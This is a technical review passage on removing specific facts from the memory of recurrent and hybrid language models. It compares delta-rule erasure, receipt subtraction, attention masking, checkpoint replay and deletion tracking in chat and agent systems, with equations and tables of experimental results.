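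An outside editor can erase at full strength, and may need to, because Gated DeltaNet normalises each head's output. If a query retrieves almost nothing except the unwanted value, erasing at 90% strength leaves a vector a tenth as long that points in the same direction, and normalisation restores most of its length. After complete erasure, normalisation enlarges any small remainder, even if it is noise, so writing a neutral value, such as the head's average value, might be safer than writing zero.

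#### Copies outside the recurrent state

A hybrid model can still retrieve the fact from its attention cache after the fact has been completely erased from the recurrent state, as in Ramesh's ward-code example.

Some recurrent layers also store exact copies of keys and values. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) adds a small cache to each Gated DeltaNet layer for the 64 tokens that changed the state most, measured by β‖e‖, where e is the difference between the new value and the value predicted from the state. Surprising content, such as an unusual name or a code, tends to score high, so the cache may well contain the item an editor wants to remove. That copy is at least easy to delete, because it has its own entry.

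A fair test of delta-rule erasure would therefore use a purely recurrent model, or also remove the attention entries. It would compare the edited run with a run without the record, and include questions about facts stored under similar keys, where the formula predicts the most damage.

### Architectures that give erasing its own controls

Several recent designs change how the layer erases. Their experiments test whether a model trained with the new rule recalls more, not whether someone editing the state from outside can cleanly remove one fact.

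#### Gated DeltaNet-2

Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, introduced the separate erase and write gates, e_t and w_t, that appear in the first section's table. If S̄ is the state after decay, the update is

S_t = S̄ + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄(e_t ⊙ k_t))k_tᵀ

The layer only erases when w_t = 0 and only adds when e_t = 0. Gated DeltaNet could already erase without writing by producing a value of zero, but the separate gates let the layer do this with any value.

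The separation does not protect other associations. The gates change only what the layer subtracts and adds along k_t, so the whole correction still enters the state along that key. Gupta and colleagues find that the output for a query q therefore changes in proportion to k_tᵀq, as under the ordinary delta rule.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained purely recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using the same state size for each rule. The table gives percent accuracy on RULER tests that hide an item in a long text, and the average over six question-answering and extraction tasks.

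| Test | Text length | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several keys | 1K | 58.0 | 72.6 |
| One of several keys | 2K | 37.0 | 51.4 |
| One of several keys | 4K | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| A number | 4K | 87.2 | 93.0 |
| A number | 8K | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| A long identifier | 1K | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| A long identifier | 2K | 54.2 | 89.8 |
| A long identifier | 4K | 60.6 | 31.8 |
| Average of six recall tasks | up to 2K | 28.1 | 29.9 |

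The test with several keys is the closest to the problem of overlapping associations, and Gated DeltaNet-2 leads on it by 10 to 15 points at every length. The large differences on the test with long identifiers are less reliable. On that test, the earlier Gated DeltaNet of Yang and colleagues, also with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 84.2% at 2K and 27.6% at 4K, much closer to Gated DeltaNet-2 than to the Gated DeltaNet in the table. Separately trained models with the same update rule can therefore differ by about 30 points, roughly as much as Gated DeltaNet-2 gains at 2K and loses at 4K.

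Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a version that keeps both gates but adds each write without first subtracting the old reading. It scored 30.9% on the test with several keys at 4K. About 3 points of the 10-point gain over Gated DeltaNet therefore remain without the delta-rule correction, which adds the other 7. When they averaged one gate's values into a single number, performance fell more for the erase gate than for the write gate.

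Better recall does not make the state safer to edit from outside. The transition in Gated DeltaNet-2 can enlarge a change, as the first section described, so a small error in an edit could grow as the model processes later text.

#### A separate address for erasing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, let the layer erase under one key and write under another. At each token, the layer computes an erase address m_t, also of length one, and an erase strength γ_t. With D_t for the decay, the update is

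S_t = S_{t-1}D_t(I − γ_t m_t m_tᵀ)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The layer erases before it writes so that the erasure cannot remove the new content. In the example, a layer holding only the 5 could erase k₁ and write 10 under k₂ at the same token. Its state would then be (6, 8), as if the 5 had never been stored.

Li and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how much each erasure changed the layer's current output. Erasing at the learned address changed it by 6.4% on average. With the same erase strengths, erasing at random addresses changed it by 14.3%, and erasing at the write key changed it by 22.3%. This suggests that the model learns to erase where the current query is not reading. It does not show that the erased content was outdated or that other facts survived. KDA did better in a separate test of reading old values back under their original keys.

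The new rule improved general performance modestly. In models with 25 billion parameters, it averaged 49.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for KDA. After further training on longer texts, the new rule scored 58.5% and KDA scored 58.3%.

#### Erasing by query

Gupta and colleagues add a direction derived from the query to the erase step of Gated DeltaNet-2. The layer reads old content along the part of the query orthogonal to the key, then subtracts some of it along the key. This correction affects the current output only to the extent that the key and query overlap.

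They trained two pairs of models with 340 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested how well the models recalled a pass-key hidden in texts of about 8,000 tokens. The extra direction raised recall from 64.4% to 91.6% in the first pair and from 50.6% to 84.2% in the second. With a fixed random direction instead, recall was 66.0% and 82.0%. The query therefore explains almost all of the gain in the first pair and very little in the second.

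Gupta and colleagues then changed the strength of this extra erasure in the trained models without changing the weights. In one model, doubling the strength raised recall at 16,000 tokens from 65.6% to 73.0%, and removing the extra erasure lowered it to 55.0%. In the other, no setting changed recall by more than 2.4 points. The adjustment applies at every token and does not target any particular fact.

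#### Separate rows

Another way to avoid overlap is to give each item its own place. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes a frozen language model with an added table whose rows correspond to short token sequences. New evidence changes a row j by a version of the delta rule:

Δ_j ← (1 − w_j)Δ_j + A_j

where w_j is the average write strength and A_j the average of the new values, each multiplied by its write strength. Rows behave like keys at right angles to each other, so a change to one row leaves the others alone. Clearing all the rows returns the model to its original readings. To remove one fact, an editor would still have to know which rows it changed and what else had been written there.

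### Subtracting a fact from an additive memory

The cleanest published erasure of a single fact comes from a memory that does not use the delta rule. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) attaches this memory, called a notebook, to a small recurrent model that reads text one byte at a time. The paper's models have 0.2 to 3.4 million parameters.

Each text in the test contained five key-value pairs among random filler words. Fountzoulas erased one pair by recomputing its writes from the original bytes and subtracting them from the memory. The test measured recall byte by byte, and chance was 3.8%.

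| Text length | Before erasure | Erased fact | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% |

When only the notebook contributed to the output, recall of the erased fact was 3.5% and 2.6%. The rest of the model was therefore not just masking a fact that could still be retrieved from the notebook.

#### What makes the subtraction work

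Erasing an association by subtracting its write depends mainly on writes being additive. In the two-key example, an additive memory would hold 5k₁ᵀ + 10k₂ᵀ = (11, 8), and subtracting 5k₁ᵀ would leave 10k₂ᵀ = (6, 8). Subtracting 5k₁ᵀ from the delta-rule state leaves (4.2, 5.6), which returns 7 for k₂ instead of 10. The delta rule wrote only 7 under k₂ because the 5 stored under k₁ already contributed 3.

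The keys also make the writes easy to reconstruct. The notebook computes each key from the fixed random vectors of the last seven bytes, and a small trained network sets the strength of each write from a window of only 16 bytes. Later writes do not depend on what the memory contains, so deletion avoids the forcing that complicates it in deep language models. Removing the fact from the input would change only the writes at the few bytes whose windows still include it.

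The vectors overlap little because they have 2,048 coordinates, and random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles. The remaining facts therefore add only a little noise to the reading for the erased key. Erasing a fact also removes the noise it added to the other readings, which may explain why recall of the other facts was slightly higher afterwards.

The notebook adds its reading to the output without normalising it, so a reading from an empty memory contributes almost nothing. In an earlier version, Fountzoulas normalised the reading, which amplified the noise from an empty memory at every position. The same could happen after an erasure in Gated DeltaNet.

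#### Why the delta rule would not work there

The notebook is a single vector rather than a matrix. It combines a key and a value by circular convolution, which multiplies their Fourier coefficients. Reading multiplies the memory's coefficients by the complex conjugates of the key's. If the key's coefficients all have magnitude one, reading with the key and then combining the result with the same key returns the whole memory. A full-strength delta-rule erasure would therefore remove every fact, and an erasure at strength β would multiply every fact by 1 − β.

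Fountzoulas gives this as the reason for using general forgetting instead of targeted erasure. The argument is only approximate for the notebook's actual keys, since the coefficients in sums of random vectors aren't exactly equal in magnitude. But it explains why the subtraction requires the original text. The editor has to know both the key and the stored value, whereas the delta rule finds the value by reading the state.

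Subtraction is harder when the notebook's optional forgetting is on. Each write then shrinks everything stored before it, so an editor has to scale down each subtracted write by the shrinkage that followed it. Facts stored before the erased one also remain slightly weaker than if it had never been written.

#### How far the result extends

The recurrent model beneath the notebook also processed the erased fact, and the subtraction does not change that model's state. Recall fell to chance because the recurrent model almost never recalled such facts on its own. In a model whose main recurrent state could recall the fact, clearing an attached memory would not be enough to erase it. Even when recall is at chance, the fact may still shift the model's probabilities slightly.

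The notebook may also be of little use in ordinary language models, which work with words or pieces of words. When Fountzoulas attached it to a word-level model of about 3 million parameters, it helped little or not at all with repeated words. A few preceding bytes often determine the next byte of a repeated word, but a few preceding words seldom determine the next word.

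## Removing a record after the conversation has continued

A user may ask a model to forget a statement long after the model has read it. In an example from Ramesh, a physician mentions a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia, describes the patient's symptoms and history, and then asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis after tests rule it out. The rest of the discussion should remain. Erasing the association under its key would not be enough, because the state already contained the diagnosis when the model processed the symptoms and history.

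Ramesh defines success as reaching the never-stored state, which is the complete state that the same model would have built from the same text with the record left out. An operator can respond to the request in four ways:

- add an instruction to forget the record;
- mask the record's entries in the attention cache, so that later tokens cannot attend to them;
- subtract a receipt, which is the saved difference that the record made to the recurrent state;
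- restore a checkpoint from before the record and process the remaining text again.

Even when a model no longer repeats the diagnosis, the diagnosis may still affect how the model processes new information. Ramesh therefore tests each method by asking the model for the deleted value, measuring the probability it assigns to a value that an attacker already suspects, and comparing the edited state with the state it would have if the record had never been stored.

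### When subtracting a receipt is exact

If the model had not read the record, its state would still be what it was just before the record. The receipt is therefore the state just after the record minus the state just before it. The question is how this difference changes as the model reads more text.

Let S⁺ be the state of one recurrent head in the run with the record and S⁻ its state in the run without it. Both follow the common update rule, but each has its own transitions and writes:

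S⁺_t = S⁺_{t-1}A⁺_t + b⁺_t,  S⁻_t = S⁻_{t-1}A⁻_t + b⁻_t

Let Δ_t = S⁺_t − S⁻_t. Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting S⁻_{t-1}A⁺_t, gives

Δ_t = Δ_{t-1}A⁺_t + F_t,  F_t = S⁻_{t-1}(A⁺_t − A⁻_t) + (b⁺_t − b⁻_t)

The term F_t is the forcing at token t. It is zero if the token has the same transition and write in both runs. If the record ends at token τ, repeating the step up to token T gives

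Δ_T = Δ_τ A⁺_{τ+1}…A⁺_T + Σ_s F_s A⁺_{s+1}…A⁺_T

where s runs from τ+1 to T. The first term is the transported receipt, and the second is the accumulated forcing. Subtracting the transported receipt from S⁺_T leaves S⁻_T plus the accumulated forcing, so it reaches the never-stored state if and only if that sum is zero.

In the two-key example of the previous section, the layer stored 5 under k₁ = (1, 0) and then 10 under k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which left the state at (9.2, 5.6). The receipt for the first write is (5, 0). The second write had full strength and no decay, so its transition removes the receipt's component along k₂:

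(5, 0)(I − k₂k₂ᵀ) = (5, 0) − 3(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

Subtracting this from (9.2, 5.6) gives (6, 8), the never-stored state.

Now suppose the layer would have written 8 under k₂ instead of 10 if it had never read the first record. The never-stored state is then (4.8, 6.4), but the subtraction still gives (6, 8). The error is (1.2, 1.6), which is the forcing, (10 − 8)k₂ᵀ.

Later text can remove the forcing. If the next token writes 9 under k₂ in both runs, it erases everything stored along k₂, including the forcing. The run with the record reaches (8.6, 4.8), and the run without it reaches (5.4, 7.2). The difference is exactly the transported receipt, still (3.2, −2.4), so subtraction works again. Subtraction can therefore work even when keys and values differ between the two runs.

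An editor can check the criterion only by computing S⁻, A⁻ and b⁻, which requires running the conversation without the record. That run already produces the never-stored state, so the criterion explains why a correction fails but does not reduce the computation needed to make one.

Spool removes expired video by composing the saved segments without it. This has the same limit as subtracting the transported receipt, because both methods give each layer exactly the same state.

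### Which receipt suits which update rule

If forcing is zero, later transitions change the receipt as they would any other edit to the state. With additive writes, they leave the receipt unchanged, so the editor can subtract it as saved. With decay alone, the editor first scales each key coordinate of the receipt by its accumulated decay. With the delta rule, the editor has to apply every later transition to the receipt in order before subtracting it.

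Ramesh recorded predictions based on this classification, then tested them on models with 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters. Ramesh excluded forcing by supplying the same later transitions and writes to both runs. The table gives the largest error relative to the size of the never-stored state.

| Model | Receipt as saved | Scaled by decay | All transitions applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
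| Falcon-H1 | 3.0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RWKV-7 | 0.518 | 0.191 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The predictions held, but the result changed when each run computed its own transitions and writes, as it would in practice. After the longest text tested, the accumulated forcing was typically 1.00 to 1.04 times as large as the whole difference between the states. Editing with even the correct receipt therefore left the state about as far from the never-stored state as not editing it at all.

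### How forcing builds up in Kimi Linear

Ramesh followed this process in Kimi Linear as the model read up to 4,096 tokens after a record. The test used six records with unique hospital ward codes, each placed after 0, 4, 16 or 64 other records. Immediately after the record, the recurrent state differed from the never-stored state by a median of 30.8% of the never-stored state's size, across 24 arrangements and all 20 recurrent layers. After 4,096 tokens, the medians were as follows:

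| Edit | Distance from never-stored state |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Receipt subtracted as saved | 27.5% |
| Receipt scaled by decay | 6.0% |
| Receipt with all transitions applied | 4.4% |

Subtracting the receipt as saved makes the state six times worse than leaving it alone. The model has already lost most of the record's original contribution, so the subtraction removes far more than is left. The fully transported receipt avoids this error but hardly helps, because nearly all of the remaining difference is forcing. The accumulated forcing was 0.67 times the size of the whole difference after 16 tokens and 0.98 times at the end. Only the first recurrent layer had cases with no forcing, and there the subtraction was exact.

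Recomputing only the start of the later text does not solve the problem either. Ramesh reprocessed the start from the checkpoint and used transport for the rest. Reprocessing an eighth of the later text left 77% of the original difference, reprocessing a quarter left 69%, and reprocessing half left 56%. Forcing arises throughout the text, so no short stretch accounts for most of it.

Receipts also take a lot of memory and time. To transport one on request, Ramesh's implementation logs the keys, decay factors and write strengths of every later token. This takes 481 KiB per token, so the log for about 88 tokens is as large as a full 41.4 MiB checkpoint of the recurrent and convolution arrays. Transporting the receipt took 9.4 milliseconds per token, while rereading the text took 1.32. Ramesh did not test updating the receipt as each token arrives, which would avoid the log but require another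 array as large as the recurrent state for every record that someone might later delete.

Saving a receipt also requires the state from just before the record, which is the recurrent part of the checkpoint that replay needs. An operator who can save receipts could therefore save checkpoints instead.

Compressing the model's weights to 8 bits does not cause the mismatch. In eight conversations, transport left 64.5% to 81.7% of the difference with the original 16-bit weights and 66.5% to 78.0% with 8-bit weights. Ramesh tested 32 records in three of Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent layers. On average, transport left 52% of the record's effect after about 90 tokens and 58% after about 530.

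### What someone can still find out

The main behavioural test used 40 synthetic conversations on topics such as shipping, archives and laboratories. Each contained three records to keep, then one to delete, which included a code, and then 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text. Ramesh fixed the conversations, prompts and analysis before running the model.

The attacker in this test knows which record to ask about and suspects a particular code. The attacker averages the log-probabilities that the model gives this code after three fixed prompts. If the average exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the conversation. Ramesh set the threshold on 40 other conversations that never contained the record, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%.

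In the table, "Lift" is the code's log-probability minus its log-probability in the never-stored run, in nats per token. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen never-stored one, so 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

| Method | Code returned | Lift | AUC | Flagged by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40 of 40 | 3.24 | 1.000 | 100% |
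| Instruction to forget | 33 of 40 | 3.12 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Transported receipt | 40 of 40 | 3.19 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Attention masking | 0 of 40 | 0.486 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Masking and transported receipt | 0 of 40 | 0.018 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
| Checkpoint replay | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

The attacker also flagged 7.5% of the never-stored conversations, so the last two rows show no detection beyond false positives.

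The instruction to forget lowered the code's probability by only about 13% per token compared with a neutral instruction of the same length.

Every code was still recallable after transport alone because the attention cache still contained the record. The cache also still contained the record in the earlier ward-code example, where the recurrent matrices were zeroed. After checkpoint replay in that example, the model's answer was that the ward code was not provided.

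Masking blocks the direct route to the record, but the recurrent arrays, the convolution arrays and the attention entries of later tokens still carry traces of it. These traces made the correct code about 1.6 times as probable per token as in the run where the record was never stored. Transport removed most of this signal, even though it left 70% of the difference in the recurrent state. Much of that difference evidently has little to do with the code, so the distance between two states is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from them. An auditor who can compare the states directly would still see immediately that they differ.

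The size of the leak is uncertain. The attacker detected 12 of the 40 masked conversations, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 5% to 50%. An attacker who adapts the prompts might do better. Having to know a candidate in advance may also be a small obstacle in practice. A patient with a cough has few plausible diagnoses, so an attacker could try each of them, though a random code would be much harder to guess.

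All 120 answers about the records to keep were correct under every method. This is limited evidence of safety, because those records came before the deleted one. The test had no questions about facts stated after it, and forcing could have changed how the model stored those facts.

In models without attention, subtraction can lower the secret's probability too much. After the longest text, the record raised the secret's log-probability by 0.55 nats per token in Mamba-2 and 0.79 in RWKV-7. After full transport, the log-probability was below that of a model that had never read the record, by 0.23 in Mamba-2 and 0.30 in RWKV-7. An unusually improbable answer could reveal that someone had deleted the record. In Falcon-H1, which has attention layers, the correction reduced the increase only from 0.80 to 0.77.

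#### The same problem in an attention cache

Pure transformers also have a form of forcing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVEraser* that deleting a passage's cached keys and values does not remove its influence from later entries, which the model computed while attending to that passage.

The method leaves the later entries as they are and trains a small adapter to produce replacement entries for the deleted passage. These should counteract the passage's remaining influence, so that the model continues as if it had never read the passage. In one test, a text gave two different numbers for the same key, and the model had to return the second after the first was deleted. On Qwen3-8B, the method was almost always correct for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Over that range, its running time grew by 29.6%, while the time needed to recompute everything after the deleted passage increased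 by a factor of 17.6.

Full recomputation was still more accurate on questions about long documents with a misleading passage, but it took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long. Li and colleagues aim only to match behaviour, and the later entries still reflect the deleted text. They did not test whether an attacker could detect that text.

### Checkpoint replay

Replay avoids having to calculate the forcing, because the model reads the later text again from a state that never contained the record. The procedure is:

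1. While the conversation is running, save the complete state at the boundaries between records.
2. When a deletion request arrives, load the newest state saved before the record.
3. Process any text between that checkpoint and the record, skip the record, and process everything after it.
4. Replace the checkpoints saved after the record, since they all contain its influence.

In all 80 conversations that Ramesh ran on Kimi Linear, including the 40 used to set the threshold, replay produced the same state as if the record had never been stored. Every recurrent, convolution and attention array matched exactly, as did the position counters and the next-token scores. Replay also matched the never-stored state in all 64 tests on Qwen3.5-4B and in the tests on Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7.

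Exact agreement is expected, because replay and the reference run carry out the same computation. The tests mainly show that the software saved and restored everything it needed. Both runs also used the same chunk boundaries, which avoided rounding differences.

#### Correcting a record instead of deleting it

Replay can also correct a record if the model reads a new version in place of the old one. In one test, Ramesh changed the diagnosis in a statement about a patient's mother from breast cancer to a benign breast lump. When the original statement was masked, the model answered that the patient had not mentioned the mother's health. When Ramesh replaced the statement and replayed the rest of the conversation, the model gave the corrected diagnosis. Reprocessing the remaining 55 tokens took 0.16 seconds.

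Ramesh repeated this with twelve other records. The model returned all twelve new values and none of the old ones, and each state matched the state from a conversation that had contained the correction from the start. The model answered 35 of 36 questions about other records exactly, and the remaining answer contained the right value plus extra text.

Errors did not accumulate over successive edits either. Ramesh formed six pairs from the same twelve records. For each pair, Ramesh deleted one member, added a new record, and then deleted the other member. All 36 resulting states matched fresh runs on the remaining records, whichever member Ramesh deleted first.

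#### What replay costs

The time needed to delete a record depends on how much text follows it. In a conversation with 128 records, deleting the newest required no reprocessing. Deleting the oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as the 6.77 seconds needed to rebuild the whole state. The average over nine positions was 3.49 seconds.

An operator can save storage by keeping fewer checkpoints, but then has to start from further back. For the same conversation, Ramesh calculated how much storage the sparser schedules would need and used the nine measurements to estimate their times.

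| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| Before every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| Every 16th | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s |
| Every 32nd | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s |

Keeping every sixteenth checkpoint cuts storage to about a fourteenth and adds 0.4 seconds. These figures exclude the attention cache, which the system can truncate to an earlier position without storing a separate copy. Replay also requires the operator to keep the text of the conversation, which may conflict with a promise to delete it.

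### Undoing only the latest tokens

Removing the end of a text is much easier than removing something from the middle, because the end has not affected any later tokens. Serving systems routinely do this in speculative decoding. A small model proposes several tokens, the main model checks them together, and the system undoes those the main model rejects. The serving program vLLM can truncate an attention cache but not a recurrent state, so it saves a copy of the recurrent state after each proposed token.

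Liou and colleagues' ReplaySSM makes these copies unnecessary. It puts the proposed tokens' inputs in the buffer it keeps alongside an older copy of the state. If the main model rejects some tokens, the system moves a pointer back and later overwrites the rejected tokens' inputs. On two models with about 120 billion parameters, this gave about 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM's speculative decoding.

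This only works for about the last 16 accepted tokens, because the system cannot separate tokens already folded into the older copy. Dropping a record from the middle of the buffer would not be exact either. In Mamba-2, the system could leave out the record's writes and decay factors, but the inputs of the following tokens would still reflect the record. In Gated DeltaNet, the system would also have to recompute the buffered corrections from the original values, and only the version with two levels of numerical precision keeps those values.

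### Avoiding replay

Some applications can tolerate traces of old information. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that maintains a computer-game character's memories using a hybrid model based on Qwen3.6-27B, running on a laptop. Preparing the character's contexts from scratch took 57.5 seconds. When a memory changes, the system deletes the old version's attention entries and reads the new version at the end of the text, but doesn't remove the old version's traces from the recurrent state.

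Xu acknowledges that this is not exact forgetting. The aim is for the character to remember, for example, that it collected three herbs, gave one away and now has two. In that test, the method gave the right number in all three attempts, while two variants that kept the new version at the old memory's position subtracted the herb twice. Important facts also survived eight rounds of scripted updates, though this test used only one character and had no comparison run on the final memories. The method may be good enough for a game, but Ramesh's results on masking suggest that it would not be enough to remove a secret.

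A different architecture can make deletion exact without replay. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) proposes SMem, in which an encoder processes each block of text separately. The model combines the blocks only when it reads from them, and reading never changes what is stored. Deleting a block's entries therefore leaves exactly the same memory as if the block had never been encoded, whatever the trained weights are. The later blocks keep their original position numbers, so a gap remains where the deleted block was.

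This independence has drawbacks. SMem's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was close to that of a transformer with the same type of position encoding, but a transformer with rotary position encoding, the type used in most current models, did 7.4% to 8.5% better. SMem's memory also grows with the text, whereas a recurrent state has a fixed size.

### Copies in later messages

Even an exact replay can leave the fact in place if a later message repeats it. Ramesh gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to remove a temporary password. If a later message quotes the password, both the replay and the never-stored reference process the quotation. The standard concerns a single record and assumes that every later message is unchanged.

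*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines how often such copies arise in chat systems with long-term memory. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later asks for advice, the replies may reveal the city even after the user deletes the original message. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore records which earlier messages the model received as input for each reply. Deleting a message also deletes every reply that used it, every reply that used one of those replies, and so on.

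In one test, users asked the system to remove a personal fact. GPT-5-nano with an ordinary memory still answered 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts, compared with 2.5% for DeLLM. Both systems answered every question about the other facts correctly.

DeLLM can be this selective because it starts each reply afresh and shows the model at most five relevant messages. In a continuous conversation with a recurrent model, every reply depends on everything before it, so the same rule would delete every reply after the record. The rule also does not remove hints in the user's own messages, such as a remark about running beside the Seine.

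Summaries make the problem worse. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) examines systems that summarize conversations and then use those summaries to write further ones. Forgetting 1% of a conversation's turns meant erasing 74.8% of the memories derived from the conversation. The system can rewrite these memories from what remains, with one model call per affected session or group of turns. When only the visible entries were deleted, an attacker with access to the stored files could recover all 35 forgotten secrets.

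### Forgetting in running agents

An agent's plans and tool calls can also depend on the deleted information. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a deletion as successful if the agent ends up in the state it would have reached had it never observed the information. Unlike Ramesh, who keeps the model's later messages as recorded, they have the model regenerate any that depended on the deleted information.

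Yao and colleagues' method records which inputs each message, summary and plan depended on. When asked to delete a fact, it finds the step where the fact first entered, restores the state from just before that step, and reruns the later steps without the fact. They tested it on three transformers, where restoring the earlier state only requires truncating the attention cache, whereas a recurrent model would need a saved checkpoint.

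The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how often the agent revealed the deleted fact in one ordinary task, and the second shows how often it did so under any of six probing questions. Both columns give ranges over three sets of tasks. In the third test, the agent had to choose between two similar providers after a user had told it to avoid one of them and then withdrawn that preference.

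| Method | Revealed in a task | Revealed under probing | Avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory entry | 86–100% | not reported | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the original text only | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Restart without the fact | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory entry had no effect, because the fact was still in the running session. Telling the agent to forget the fact seemed to work on some tasks but failed on more direct questions, including one about what it had been told to forget. In the provider test, no agent mentioned the withdrawn preference, yet most still acted on it. An agent that had never heard the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, and replay restored exactly that rate.

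Yao and colleagues also prove that if the fact enters at step τ of T, exact deletion needs at least T − τ + 1 new steps in the worst case. The proof assumes that an editor can only read stored states and run the agent forward, so it does not rule out arithmetic on the state, such as the subtraction that gave (6, 8) in the two-key example. In deep models, forcing has so far prevented such arithmetic from being exact.

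Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a restart. Much of this reduction comes from reusing the unchanged beginning of the conversation. An ordinary cache also allows this, and a restart with one recomputed 202 tokens. The rest comes from later turns unrelated to the deleted fact, because replay could read their recorded text instead of generating it again. This was possible only because the test labeled these turns, which someone would have to identify in a real conversation.

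The method also keeps the user's later messages, even if the user would have written something else without the deleted fact, and it assumes that the agent has not yet done anything irreversible because of that fact. Replay simulates calls to tools with lasting effects so it does not send an email or make a payment a second time, but it cannot undo the original email or payment.
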